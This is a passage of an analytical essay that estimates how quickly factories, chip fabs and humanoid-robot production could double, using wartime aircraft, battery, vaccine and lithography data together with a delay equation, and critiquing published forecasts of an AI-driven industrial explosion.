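The wartime multipliers measure output, which grew faster than factories did. *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the official history of the US Army's air arm, reports that American plants making airframes, engines and propellers had 9.5 million square feet of floor space at the start of 1939, 13.1 million a year later and 25.5 million at the start of 1941. Floor space therefore doubled in about 12 months during 1940, and its average doubling time over the two years was 17 months. Much of the growth came from extending existing plants, and British and French orders paid for a good part of it.

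Entirely new plants took longer. At the time of the Pearl Harbor attack in December 1941, none of the new combat-aircraft plants that the government had authorised since June 1940 had produced a plane, and none reached full production before 1943. Production in the first year of the war relied on the old plants, which had been much enlarged. They could increase output partly because most had been running little more than one shift a day.

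Some of the delay came before construction began. During the summer of 1940, manufacturers refused to sign contracts while Congress argued over how much profit they could make and how quickly they could write off new buildings. Seven weeks after Congress funded 4,000 planes, the War Department had contracts for only 33. Factories also took time to raise output after their buildings were finished. In December 1942, nearly two years after the government signed contracts for four large bomber plants in the interior of the country, the plants were running at 20% of capacity or less.

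Existing plants also became much more productive. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) used monthly records from 61 American aircraft plants to separate the effect of demand from the military's habit of giving orders to the best plants. It relied on shifts in strategy, such as a decision to buy more bombers and fewer fighters, that were unrelated to how well any one plant was run. Each extra 1% of demand raised an average plant's productivity by about a third of a percent. The gain was larger in plants that were already short of capacity, which changed their production methods, sent more work to subcontractors and kept absenteeism down.

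The 17-month figure for floor space is therefore a better guide to how fast factories multiply than the 8-month figure for fighter planes. The 8-month figure shows what an industry can do when it has idle shifts and inefficient methods to improve, but an automated economy might use up such slack early.

### Why the forecast from components came out lower

Denain and Rivière checked their forecast from reference classes against a second one based on factories and parts. Both forecasts assume that the demand shock comes at the end of 2027, when companies would be making about 200,000 humanoid robots a year, and estimate the annual production rate at the end of 2030. The reference classes give 10 to 30 million robots a year. Based on factories and parts, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would take unusual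 luck.

The higher forecast is easy to reproduce. It assumes that the doubling time for humanoid robot production will have lengthened to nine months by the end of 2027, so production would grow 2.5-fold a year. The acceleration factor raises that multiplier to between 3.5 and 5.5. Over three years, production would grow from 200,000 robots a year to roughly 9 to 34 million a year.

But companies would spend much of 2028 building factories. If output follows its old trend that year and accelerates only in the following two years, the same arithmetic gives 6 to 15 million, so the delay alone explains much of the gap.

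The supply of parts suggests a similar number. Denain and Rivière think a demand shock could raise output of the gearboxes in humanoids' joints 10- to 30-fold, which would be enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Aircraft makers could speed up at once because they had spare shifts, but an industry whose plants are already full has to wait for new ones. A forecaster who uses a growth rate from a past boom should therefore ask when the faster growth would begin.

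### Ordinary and emergency growth

*Probabilistic feasibility space of scaling up green hydrogen supply* (Odenweller, Ueckerdt and colleagues, 2022) used a fuller statistical method to study how fast the world could install electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Total capacity was about 0.6 gigawatts (GW) in 2021, and climate plans called for thousands of times as much by 2050.

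They simulated 10,000 growth paths. For each one, a computer drew a starting capacity for 2023 and an annual growth rate *b* at random from two bell-shaped distributions. Capacity *C* then grew towards a ceiling *M*, the amount that policy and the market would support in that year:

next year's capacity = *C* + *b* × *C* × (1 − *C*/*M*)

For example, if *b* is 39% and the ceiling is 1,000 GW, an industry with 100 GW adds 35 GW in a year, or 35%, close to its full growth rate. At 800 GW it adds 62 GW, or less than 8%. The ceiling rose over time because the market for hydrogen hardly existed yet.

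The starting capacity was uncertain because most announced projects were only plans. According to Carbon Brief's *Can ‘green hydrogen’ grow fast enough for 1.5C?* (2023), a plain-language account by the same researchers, more than 80% of the capacity announced for 2024 had no final investment decision. Odenweller and colleagues assumed that developers would build an average of 30% of the projects then at the feasibility-study stage.

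For the growth rate they made two separate sets of cases:

- Ordinary growth came from wind and solar power between 1995 and 2010, measured over every seven-year stretch. The average was 39% a year for the world, a doubling time of 25 months, and 50% for the European Union.
- Emergency growth came from eleven technologies that had spread unusually fast, including American aircraft and cargo ships in the Second World War, French nuclear power, Chinese high-speed rail and smartphones. The average was 126% a year, which means doubling in about 10 months.

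The electrolyser study treats ordinary and emergency growth separately because emergency growth depends on a decision. Governments would have to guarantee revenue, put up money and coordinate the whole supply chain, and nobody can estimate from growth statistics how likely they are to do so. Each set of results therefore estimates what would happen if electrolysers grew in that way. The European Union's target of 100 GW by 2030 had a 0.2% chance of being met under ordinary growth and a 49% chance under emergency growth.

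Over seven years, capacity would grow 10-fold at the average ordinary rate and about 300-fold at the average emergency rate. Pooling them would have hidden this difference, because a rate halfway between the two gives about 67-fold growth, which matches neither situation.

The simulations also show how quickly uncertainty about a growth rate compounds. Half of the ordinary growth rates for the world fell between 31% and 47% a year, but by 2040 the middle half of the simulated capacities ran from 246 to 1,121 GW. In some years the results formed two clusters, one of paths that had not yet taken off and one of paths that had nearly reached the ceiling. Few paths fell in between, so a single central forecast for such a year would be one of the less likely outcomes.

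The emergency set is mixed, because it includes smartphones, which people bought by choice. Within it, only American wartime production and Covid-19 vaccinations grew by more than 100% a year, and Odenweller and colleagues excluded the vaccinations as an outlier. The vaccination data measure injections given rather than doses made, so they are weak evidence of how fast factories can multiply.

### Guesses about help from AI

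Neither study allows for AI that runs the expansion. In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make a scale-up 2 to 10 times faster than past ones, because advanced AI would help manage factory construction and the first humanoid robots could work on further factories around the clock. He doesn't derive the numbers from these reasons. A commenter on the LessWrong copy similarly describes starting from the wartime scale-up and adjusting upwards by perhaps a factor of five.

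Todd's figures for growth without such help depend heavily on whether car factories are converted to make robots. The world's car factories produce about 135 billion kilograms of cars a year. If they could produce half that weight in robots, they would make nearly a billion 80-kilogram robots a year, and Todd thinks they might reach that rate in under five years. Starting from 10,000 robots a year and doubling output annually, as Tesla did with cars in many years, would take 17 years. He treats growth of 30% a year, which many large companies have sustained, as a lower bound. But weight is a crude guide because a robot has more motors and joints than a car, as a different LessWrong commenter points out.

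A guess that seems cautious can also imply fast growth. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation about AI timelines, one speaker expects 100 million or a billion humanoid robots to be in use 10 to 20 years after a working prototype. Starting from 10,000 robots, the number in use would have to double every 7 to 18 months for the whole period.

The starting estimate should not include Todd's multiplier, because a forecaster who mixes it in can no longer tell how much of the estimate comes from past scale-ups and how much from a guess about AI.

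### An example of a starting estimate

The following illustrative calculation estimates how long a complex manufacturing industry takes to double when people run it, demand is strong and the rest of the economy supplies its inputs. The weights are judgements, and another forecaster could reasonably choose different ones.

| Case | Annual multiplier | Doubling time (months) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
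| Synthetic rubber, US | 4.65 | 5.4 | 4% |
| Covid-19 vaccine output, world, 2021 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 10% |
| Tanks, US | 4.47 | 5.6 | 4% |
| Tanks, Soviet Union | 1.91 | 13 | 4% |
| Battery capacity, world, 2022 | 1.72 | 15 | 20% |
| Artillery shells, US and EU | 1.7 | 16 | 4% |
| Aircraft factory floor space, US, 1939–40 | 1.64 | 17 | 10% |
| Battery capacity, world, end 2021 to end 2025 | 1.45 | 22 | 20% |
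| Displays, largest sheet of glass, 2002–09 | 1.33 | 29 | 20% |
| Drones, world | 1.32 | 30 | 4% |

Batteries get the most weight because the figures are good and companies built new plants. They appear twice, as the best year and as the longer average, because weak demand slowed growth in the later years. Displays resemble other precision industries, but the growth in glass size is only a placeholder for growth in capacity. Vaccine output rose 4.6-fold in seven months and then levelled off, so the table lists 4.6-fold as the growth for a full year. Vaccines get a low weight because most of the doses came from existing buildings. The table uses floor space instead of fighter planes, since including both would count the aircraft industry twice.

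To get a range, line up the cases from fastest to slowest and add up the weights. The median is the case at which the total passes 50%. The middle 80% runs from the case at 10% to the case at 90%. Here is how both change with the list:

| Version | Median (months) | Middle 80% (months) |
|---|---|---|
| All ten cases | 17 | 5.5 to 29 |
| Without vaccines | 17 | 13 to 29 |
| Without vaccines and synthetic rubber | 22 | 15 to 29 |
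| Without the two cases most clearly short of demand | 15 | 5.5 to 17 |
| With slow and failed scale-ups added | 22 | 5.5 to no doubling |

Vaccine growth was the fastest on the list while it lasted. Dropping vaccines doesn't change the median, but it moves the fast end of the range from 5.5 months to 13. The fourth version removes displays and the longer battery average, on the grounds that those industries could have grown faster with more buyers.

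The last version moves a fifth of the weight to industries that struggled to grow. Lithium mining gets 5%, because its output grew by only about a third a year between 2020 and 2022, a rate that doubles output every 28 months, while prices rose sharply. The other 15% goes to hypothetical industries that had eager buyers but never doubled. That share is invented, because nobody has counted such industries, but setting it to zero would also be an assumption.

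The median stays between 15 and 22 months throughout, so a starting estimate of about a year and a half is fairly reliable, but the ends of the range are not. For example, the estimated chance of a six-month doubling time depends almost entirely on three cases in this list: vaccines, American tanks and synthetic rubber.

The weights also implicitly assume a mix of ordinary and emergency growth. The ordinary cases, batteries and displays, have 60% of the weight and a median of 22 months. The wartime and vaccine cases have 40% and a median of 13 months. Someone who is confident that governments would treat automated industry as an emergency should use the 13-month median, which follows the distinction Odenweller and colleagues made between the two kinds of growth.

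### Common errors

Most lists of fast scale-ups consist of successes, because people remember the industries that grew. Odenweller and colleagues chose wind and solar power as the fastest-growing energy technologies in history, used their years of fastest growth, and excluded any growth rate below 15% a year, so even their "ordinary" case is based on successful technologies.

Industry totals already include the failures of individual companies, so adding famous failures to the list does not always correct its bias toward successes. National aircraft totals, for example, include the aircraft maker Higgins's New Orleans plant, which cost the US government over $23 million and produced two planes before the war ended. World battery figures likewise include the battery maker Northvolt's troubles. Industry totals leave out whole industries that never grew large enough for anyone to study. It helps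 to write down a rule for choosing cases before looking at any growth rates, such as including every complex product that buyers could not get enough of for at least a year.

Measuring growth from a tiny base inflates the rate, even in large programmes. The United States made 18 tanks in 1939, 365 in 1940, about 4,000 in 1941 and 37,000 in 1943. Output up to 1943 grew by an average factor of 6.7 a year counted from 1939, 4.7 from 1940 and 3.0 from 1941. The same problem affects humanoid robots. Extending their current trend gives about 75 million a year in 2031. Denain and Rivière themselves call this speculative, and they slow the trend before adding a demand shock. As with vaccines, it helps to start counting only once output is substantial, say a tenth of its later peak.

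Measures are also easy to mix up. American aircraft output grew about 16-fold between 1939 and 1944 by number of planes, but 64-fold by weight, because the planes got bigger. It therefore doubled about every 15 months by number and every 10 by weight. The hydrogen study measures most of its emergency cases by a stock, such as everything built so far, rather than by annual production. A shipyard that launches 100 ships every year has built 100 after one year and 200 after two, so its stock doubles although its output hasn't grown.

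"Twice as fast" is ambiguous too. Denain and Rivière use a factor of two to mean that the annual multiplier doubles, while in Todd's guess it presumably means that growth takes half the time. An industry growing by 10% a year would grow by 120% a year in the first sense and by 21% in the second.

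## How well the estimate carries over to chip fabs

The starting estimate of about a year and a half comes from battery, display and vaccine factories, whose products are much easier to make than advanced chips. The estimate carries over to leading-edge fabs, which make the most advanced generation of chips, only if what they have in common with those factories determines how quickly fabs can multiply.

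The table compares one large plant of each kind, except that the vaccine column gives the cost of a single production line. Most entries are rounded engineering values, which are accurate enough to show tenfold or hundredfold differences but need checking before use in a model.

| Feature | Batteries | Displays | mRNA vaccines | Leading-edge chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process steps | A few dozen | About 100 | A few dozen | Over 1,000 |
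| Finest tolerance | About a micrometre | A few micrometres | Particles of about 100 nanometres, which form by themselves | A few nanometres |
| Cleanliness | Very dry air | Clean room | Sterile | Strictest clean room |
| Time to make a batch | 2–4 weeks | 1–2 weeks | 60–110 days, with tests | About 3 months |
| Ramp, including yield learning | 1 year to over 5 | About 1 year | 3–4 months | 1–2 years |
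| Makers of the scarcest machine | Many | Two main ones | Several | One |
| Cost | $2–5 billion | $6–7 billion | $80 million | Over $20 billion |

The number of steps matters because losses compound. If every step ruins one product in a thousand, 90% of products survive a process with 100 steps, but only 37% survive one with 1,000. To reach 90% with 1,000 steps, a fab has to cut its losses to one in ten thousand at each step.

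Slow batches make those losses harder to find. In an 18-month ramp, engineers who wait for finished wafers have time for only about six rounds of making a change and seeing the result, while a battery maker with a three-week process would have time for 26. Chipmakers partly get around this by measuring wafers during production and running many trials in parallel.

Contamination can do about as much damage in a vaccine plant as in a fab, but vaccine plants can add capacity with small, cheap machines, such as Pfizer's mixers. Chipmakers can add lithography machines, but the most advanced ones cost roughly $200 million each and come from a single company.

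### Where the likeness to displays breaks down

Display plants look like the best comparison for chip fabs. Like fabs, they deposit a thin film, project a pattern onto it with light (lithography), etch away the unwanted parts and repeat. They also take a similar time to build. BOE's plant in Hefei took about two years.

Chip fabs differ from display factories in the size of the features they print. The finest lines on a display are a few micrometres wide, roughly a hundred times wider than those on a leading-edge chip. Ordinary ultraviolet lamps can print a display, but the finest chip layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Air and glass absorb EUV, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and focus the light with mirrors. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells such machines. A dust particle too small to matter on a display can ruin a chip.

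Displays have a fifth of the weight in the starting estimate, and part of that industry's growth also came from using larger sheets of glass. Chipmakers have not made a similar change since the early 2000s, when the largest wafers in production reached 300 millimetres. Dropping the display row shortens the median from 17 months to 15, which is probably the wrong direction for chips. Any correction therefore has to come from the chip industry's own record.

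Display factories remain a good guide to how long chip fabs take to build and ramp up. They are also a good guide to parts of the chip industry that work at similar scales, such as advanced packaging, which joins several finished chips into a single unit using much coarser wiring than that inside the chips.

### Build and ramp times

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's leading-edge chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". *TSMC to Elon Musk* (Nenni, 2026) reports the remark as advice to Musk, who was planning his own fab. Wei had an interest in stressing the difficulty, but TSMC has more experience building such plants than anyone else.

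The engineering company Exyte has worked on close to 300 fabs. One of its executives, Herbert Blaschitz, is quoted in Semiconductor Digest as saying that a very large fab in Taiwan took about 20 months. He put the usual time from permits and design to first wafers at 38 months in the United States and 34 in Europe. None of these figures includes the ramp to full production.

Blaschitz mainly credits experience. Taiwanese construction drawings leave out half of what Western ones contain, because the crews do this work every day. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* instead blames American permits and the lack of round-the-clock construction. Both explanations could be right. TSMC's first fab in Arizona took nearly five years from groundbreaking to production, but it now plans to build later ones there in about two years, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC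 to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*.

Faster construction would shorten only part of the time needed to bring a fab into production. A large fab costs over $20 billion, including $4–6 billion for the building. It holds about 2,000 machines, each with about 50 pipe and cable connections. TSMC had finished building its second Arizona fab by April 2026, but volume production is due in the third quarter of 2027, at least 15 months later. Installing and tuning the equipment can take as long as building a whole battery plant.

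TSMC may soon build a fab in less than Wei's two years. In October 2026 it announced an additional fab in the Taiwanese city of Tainan, with volume production planned for the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months later (张 2026, *台积电法说会*). But TSMC may have prepared the site or started building before the announcement, so the full build time could be longer.

Wei has also argued that a company can't use money to enter leading-edge chipmaking quickly. In Tom's Hardware's *TSMC very nervous about AI bubble concerns despite another record setting quarter*, he says that designing a complex chip for a new process takes two to three years, and that qualifying it and raising production takes another one or two. This is a good argument about new competitors, but it applies much less to a company that copies a working fab to make more of an existing chip, which is the relevant case for factory multiplication.

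### The supply of lithography machines

ASML's *Financial performance*, from its 2025 annual report, lists 44 EUV machines sold in 2024 and 48 in 2025. Four of the 48 were high-NA machines, a newer type that can print finer features. Sales of the standard low-NA type rose only from 42 to 44.

In July 2026, ASML (2026) put its capacity for the year at around 65 low-NA machines, up nearly 50% from 44 a year earlier. That is slightly above the average yearly growth of battery capacity from 2021 to 2025. Part of the increase was probably a recovery, because ASML had already sold about 53 EUV machines in 2023. ASML planned to add 30% in 2027 and was studying another 30% for 2028, which would bring capacity to about 85 machines and then 110.

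ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in a July interview published by ASML (2026) that the company already had nearly all the EUV orders it needed for 2027. By October, ASML no longer expected its planned output for 2027 and 2028 to meet demand and was looking for ways to add more than 30% in 2028, according to Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026). Growth is now limited more by supply than by demand, so ASML's current growth rate is better evidence of how fast an industry can expand than battery growth after 2022, when demand was the tighter limit.

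This figure is still the growth rate of a toolmaker's output, but fab capacity depends on the number of machines in use, which grows more slowly. ASML sold roughly 300 EUV machines from 2018 to 2025, not counting a few dozen earlier ones. If all 300 are still running, adding 65, 85 and 110 machines in successive years would increase the stock by 22%, 23% and 24%. At that pace, the stock would double in about 40 months. Even if ASML raised its output by 30% every year from then on, growth in the stock would approach 30% a year but never exceed it.

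Chipmakers can also get more out of each machine. ASML's newest low-NA model processes more wafers than its predecessors, and the company sells upgrades for machines already in fabs. Many of these upgrades are software changes that interrupt production only briefly. ASML's executives expected revenue from service and upgrades to grow by over 30% in 2026. Capacity is therefore growing faster than the number of machines, though nobody has published by how much.

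### The chip industry's own fastest growth

Since 2023, the chip industry has had its own surge in demand, for AI chips. This surge is a useful control because the same companies had to expand several kinds of production for the same customers.

Advanced packaging grew fastest among the capacity figures that TSMC has published. Its main version, CoWoS, places processors beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds them data quickly. TrendForce reports that TSMC expects CoWoS capacity to grow by more than 80% a year from 2022 to 2027, or about 19-fold in total. Another version, SoIC, stacks chips directly on each other. The Tribune's *TSMC projects 70% annual growth in 2nm capacity through 2028* gives more than 90% a year for SoIC, while Focus Taiwan gives more than 80% for both. The last part of the period in these figures is a forecast.

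The Tribune also puts growth in TSMC's capacity for 3-nanometre chips at about 25% a year over the same five years. It is hard to believe that this figure covers only 3-nanometre chips, because TSMC began volume production of them only at the end of 2022, and growth from such a small base should have been far faster. The figure may cover several advanced generations, which would make it more useful here. The 25% rate is close to the estimated growth in the stock of EUV machines.

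TSMC projects growth of 70% a year from 2026 to 2028 for its newest chips, the 2-nanometre generation and a successor called A16. But 2-nanometre chips entered volume production only in late 2025 and made up 8% of the company's wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Growth in one new generation is a poor guide to growth in total capacity. Some of TSMC's new 3-nanometre capacity also comes from converting 5-nanometre equipment.

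TSMC has also sped up construction. It now builds or converts nine fab phases a year, up from a past average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. Its investment is rising from about $41 billion in 2025 to $60–64 billion in 2026, and its finance chief said equipment supply was tight.

For HBM, sales figures are easier to find than capacity figures. In statements to investors, Micron, one of the three main producers, has estimated the market at about $4 billion in 2023, $16 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025. Sales grew fourfold in 2024 and 2.2-fold in 2025, but part of that growth came from higher prices and from producers moving wafers from ordinary memory to HBM. ASML expects its own revenue from memory makers to rise by 75% in 2026. That is a sign of heavy investment in new capacity, but the figure covers all kinds of memory, and newer memory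 chips need more lithography per wafer.

| Quantity | Period | Annual multiplier | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM sales, by value | 2023–25 | about 3.0 | 8 |
| SoIC packaging capacity, TSMC | 2022–27, partly forecast | over 1.8 or 1.9 | 13–14 at most |
| CoWoS packaging capacity, TSMC | 2022–27, partly forecast | over 1.8 | 14 at most |
| Newest chip generation, TSMC | 2026–28, forecast | 1.7 | 16 |
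| Low-NA EUV machines made | 2025–26 | 1.48 | 21 |
| Low-NA EUV machines made | 2026–28, planned or under study | 1.3 | 32 |
| Advanced wafer capacity, TSMC | 2022–27, partly forecast | about 1.25 | 37 |
| EUV machines in use | 2025–28, calculated | about 1.23 | 40 |
| *Battery capacity, world* | *2022* | *1.72* | *15* |
| *Battery capacity, world* | *End 2021 to end 2025* | *1.45* | *22* |
| *Largest display glass* | *2002–09* | *1.33* | *29* |

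Packaging capacity has grown about as fast as batteries did in their best year, and has kept up that pace for longer. It started small, and most of its machines are less specialised than EUV tools. Wafer capacity at the same company apparently grew less than a third as fast. Weak demand explains some of the difference, because phones and computers used most advanced wafers at first and sales of both were low in 2023. But the shortage of EUV machines in 2026 suggests that supply has since become the main limit.

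A starting estimate of about a year and a half seems reasonable for packaging but is probably too fast for leading-edge wafers. For those wafers, a range of 21 to 40 months is easier to defend. The fast end is based on the growth of ASML's output in 2026, and the slow end on the growth of the EUV stock. This range assumes human labour and today's methods.

### A fab and a battery plant in the delay equation

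The delay equation, *λ* = *r* × e^(−*λτ*), shows how much of this slowness could come from construction and ramp times alone. The midpoints of Wei's ranges are 30 months to build a fab and 18 months to ramp up production. With even spending and a steady ramp, the average delay is half of each, or 15 + 9 = 24 months. If an experienced company needs 12 months for each stage of a battery plant, the delay is 6 + 6 = 12 months.

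With *r* = 1 for both kinds of plant,

fab: *λ* = e^(−2*λ*) = 0.43, which means doubling in 19.5 months

battery plant: *λ* = e^(−*λ*) = 0.57, which means doubling in 14.7 months

The fab's delay is twice as long, but its doubling time is only a third longer. Other build and ramp times give these results, all in months:

| Plant | Build | Ramp | Average delay | Doubling time, *r* = 1 | Doubling time, *r* = 5 |
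|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery, experienced company | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14.7 | 6.3 |
| Fab, fast Taiwanese case | 20 | 12 | 16 | 16.4 | 7.4 |
| Fab, Wei's midpoints | 30 | 18 | 24 | 19.5 | 9.5 |
| Fab, United States | 38 | 24 | 31 | 22 | 11.2 |
| Battery, struggling new producer | 24 | 60 | 42 | 26 | 13.8 |

The struggling battery maker, whose five-year ramp is the slow case the IEA warned about, takes longer to double than any of the fabs, so experience can evidently matter more than the product. The gap between fabs and battery plants widens as capital becomes more productive. At *r* = 5, the fab with Wei's midpoints takes 50% longer to double than the good battery plant.

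The assumption that spending is spread evenly is rough for a fab, because machines make up about three-quarters of the cost and arrive late. Suppose the owner pays for the building an average of 18 months before first output, and for the machines six months before. The average delay then falls to 18 months and the doubling time to about 17 months. But the toolmakers had to commit workers and parts long before they delivered the machines, so part of the delay has shifted to their industry.

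In all three fab cases, capital could double much faster than the stock of EUV machines is growing. Long construction times can't explain the difference unless *r* is well below 1. More likely, ASML and its suppliers have invested too little to grow faster. They had good reason to be careful, since a toolmaker that expands for a boom can be left with idle plants when orders fall.

### Would chips hold back everything else?

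A commenter on Part 1 of Binder's series thought it could be difficult to double leading-edge chip production every year with current technology. The commenter still expected a fairly fast industrial explosion, but wanted someone to analyse the chip bottleneck.

Binder replied that people were confusing how fast the economy could grow from the equipment that exists today with how fast it could grow with today's technology once it had the right mix of equipment. Part 1 addresses the second question. With the right mix, he argued, the chip sector's share of capital stays small even under pessimistic cost assumptions, and a larger sector can make up for longer lead times. The commenter doubted that spending could expand such a complex sector so quickly, and suggested that chips might become the bottleneck at the fourth doubling, if not at the first.

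The delay equation supports Binder on his own question. Suppose that chip plants and their toolmakers make up 5% of capital and have a two-year delay, while everything else has a six-month delay. With *r* = 1, the growth rate solves

*λ* × (0.95 × e^(0.5*λ*) + 0.05 × e^(2*λ*)) = 1

The solution is *λ* = 0.66, which means the economy doubles in 12.6 months. Without the slow chip sector, it would double in 11.8 months. Even if chips took up 20% of capital, it would double in about 14 months.

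The same calculation also shows how hard it would be to reach that growth rate. At that rate, the chip sector would need about 2.8 times as much capital under construction as in use. If the stock of EUV machines had to grow as fast as the economy, ASML would need to add about 280 machines within a year to the roughly 300 in use at the end of 2025. That is more than four times its capacity for 2026, and deliveries would then have to nearly double every year. If ASML grew 30% a year, it would never catch up. The commenter's worry therefore applies to the transition, which Part 1 does not model.

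Another reader asked whether the bottleneck argument applies to all chips or only leading-edge ones, since EUV lithography might be hard to scale up while older kinds of chip would be much easier. This distinction weakens the argument. Motor controllers, sensors and power switches don't need EUV, and companies have also made fairly advanced processors with the previous kind of lithography machine, deep-ultraviolet immersion. ASML expects to ship about 130 of these older machines in 2026. Processors made with them need more electricity and more wafer area for the same computing, so a shortage of EUV machines would make AI labour more expensive but wouldn't stop its growth.

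The added expense depends on how much computing a robot or an AI worker needs. In Binder's central estimate, one server with eight AI processors replaces over a hundred workers. That figure rests on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, which could plausibly range over four orders of magnitude. When he makes both robots and computing ten times as expensive, the economy still doubles in just over two years with plants running today's hours. He concedes that a factor of 1,000 could seriously slow growth, though he expects falling computing costs to end the slowdown before long.

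Several kinds of evidence could narrow the disagreement:

- **ASML's output in 2028.** It has had orders for that year since mid-2026. If it still makes only about 110 low-NA machines while customers want many more, the commenter's case becomes stronger. An output of 150 would support Binder.
- **The cause of any shortfall.** A shortage of trained staff or money could ease much sooner than a shortage of precision mirrors, if the mirrors take a fixed time to make.
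- **The chip sector's share of capital.** Binder's model may hide chip plants and their toolmakers inside broader industries. He has said that separating them should be easy and that he plans to do it.
- **Computing per job.** Records from working robots would show how many advanced processors each one keeps busy, and how much more it would cost to run them on older chips.

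## How automated labour changes the estimate

People built and ran every factory behind the starting estimate. Machines that did all of this work could speed up growth by shortening the average delay between spending and output (*τ*) and by running plants for more hours a week, which gets more out of the same capital (*r*). But the economy would also have to build its own robots and computers.

### Which delays automation could shorten

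Binder estimated these delays industry by industry. He counts the time needed to make or build something but not the time spent in a queue. A large power transformer, for example, takes about three months to make, although buyers wait years for one. Leaving out the queue makes sense for an economy that already has enough transformer factories, but an economy that starts with today's factories would have to build more first.

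In his advanced AI scenario, he shortens most delays and keeps a few fixed:

| Delay | Today | With advanced AI | Basis for the AI figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permits and administration | Varies | None | Assumed |
| Building a factory | Usually 1–2 years | Fastest pace on record | Seen at a few plants, assumed for all |
| Commissioning in heavy industry and chip fabs | Varies | About a third as long | Assumed |
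| Making an advanced chip wafer | 90 days | 30 days | Assumed |
| Making most other manufactured goods | 1–3 weeks | A third as long | Assumed |
| Transport | Varies | 1.3 to 3 times faster | Assumed |
| Growing crops | 60 days | 48 days | Assumed |
| Curing precast concrete | 2 weeks | 2 weeks | Held fixed |
| Growing cells for biological drugs | 30–60 days | 30–60 days | Held fixed |

Today's times come from industry data and engineering references, while the shorter times are mostly judgements. Some of these judgements are easy to defend. For example, many building crews work a single shift, so robots working around the clock could clearly finish sooner, though not in a third of the time if the concrete still has to harden.

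In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder suggests that robot crews could build a factory in three to six months. He gives Tesla's Shanghai plant as current best practice, at 168 days, but the plant took ten to twelve months to reach saleable cars. Correcting this hardly changes his results. If construction takes twelve months instead of six, the average delay for buildings rises from three months to six, and the economy in his model doubles in 12.6 months instead of 11.9.

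The time it takes to process a wafer matters more for chip fabs. Wafers spend much of their 90 days waiting for a free machine. A fab with spare machines could finish them sooner, but it would get less output from its capital. It could also ramp up faster. An 18-month ramp has six rounds of trial and correction, which engineers could complete in six months if a wafer took one month.

The delay equation shows roughly what each change could do for an American fab. All times are in months, and *r* is 1:

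| Change | Build | Ramp | Average delay | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 24 | 31 | 22 |
| Build at the fast Taiwanese pace | 20 | 24 | 22 | 19 |
| Robots halve that build time | 10 | 24 | 17 | 17 |
| Faster wafers also cut the ramp by two-thirds | 10 | 8 | 9 | 13 |

Human crews have already achieved the first improvement. The other two are assumptions, and the largest gain comes from a faster production ramp-up, which has the least evidence behind it. Cutting the total delay by about 70% shortens the doubling time by only 40%. None of these improvements would help if lithography machines were still scarce, so automation would also have to speed up their production.

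### Two quick estimates of about a year

An appendix to Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought gives two rough estimates of how fast the number of robots could double at first. Both assume today's physical technology and plenty of cheap AI to control the machines.

The first compares the value that factories add in a year with the capital they use. Davidson and Hadshar cite the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, for the claim that US manufacturing added $2.6 billion of value in 2022 with $5.4 billion of physical capital. They must mean trillions, because Binder, who also uses BEA data, counts about $27 trillion of private physical capital in the whole economy, and manufacturing must account for more than one five-thousandth of it.

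The ratio is about two years in either unit. The amounts still need checking against BEA's tables, including whether the capital figure covers software and patents, which BEA also counts as fixed assets. The note's summary table inverts both formulas. The doubling time should be capital divided by annual output, as in the examples in the text.

Davidson and Hadshar treat a two-year payback as a two-year doubling time. But if factories reinvest continuously, the first new machines start producing long before the two years are up. A two-year payback means *r* = 0.5 per year, so

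doubling time = ln 2 ÷ 0.5 = 1.39 years, or about 17 months

This assumes that new capital starts work immediately. If it takes an average of one year to start, the growth rate *λ* satisfies *λ* = 0.5 × e^(−*λ*), which gives 0.35 per year, and the doubling time is back to about two years.

Davidson and Hadshar then adjust for automation. Labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital. They expect the gains from running factories around the clock to outweigh the cost of the robots that replace it. They also think better management by AI could cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

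The management factor accounts for much of the result, but Binder's evidence suggests it should be much smaller. Within a typical US manufacturing industry, plants at the 90th percentile produce roughly 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of the spread to things AI could fix, such as poor management and low spending on research. That implies a gain of perhaps 10 to 15%, unless AI could run factories much better than the best human managers.

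The second estimate is of how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. Davidson and Hadshar assume that a robot would work three times as many hours and be twice as productive, so it would produce $240,000 of value a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

That price includes only a small charge for the factory that made the robot, because the owner spreads the factory's cost over many years. A robot population that doubled every year would need new factories much sooner. Suppose owners now spread the cost over ten years, and it makes up a share *s* of the robot's price. If robots double in the time they take to pay for themselves, the doubling time *T* in years solves

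*T* = (1 − *s* + 10*s*/*T*) ÷ 2.4

where 2.4 is the value a robot produces in a year divided by its price. *T* is one year if *s* is 16%, about a year and a half if *s* is 50%, and two years if the whole price pays for factories. Davidson and Hadshar reach the same range of one to two years by a rougher argument. They then shorten it to about a year or less, because AI would replace the human cognitive labour that goes into making a robot.

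They give this method less weight than the first, which seems right. A robot earns a human wage only while manual labour is scarce, and a large robot population would end that scarcity. By similar arithmetic, Binder's cheaper robot, at $30,000, would pay for itself in six weeks, but nobody could build factories for a whole new robot population in that time.

The paper's main text gives an initial doubling time on the order of a year, while its appendix ends with "a few years, rather than months or decades".

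### Binder's input-output calculation

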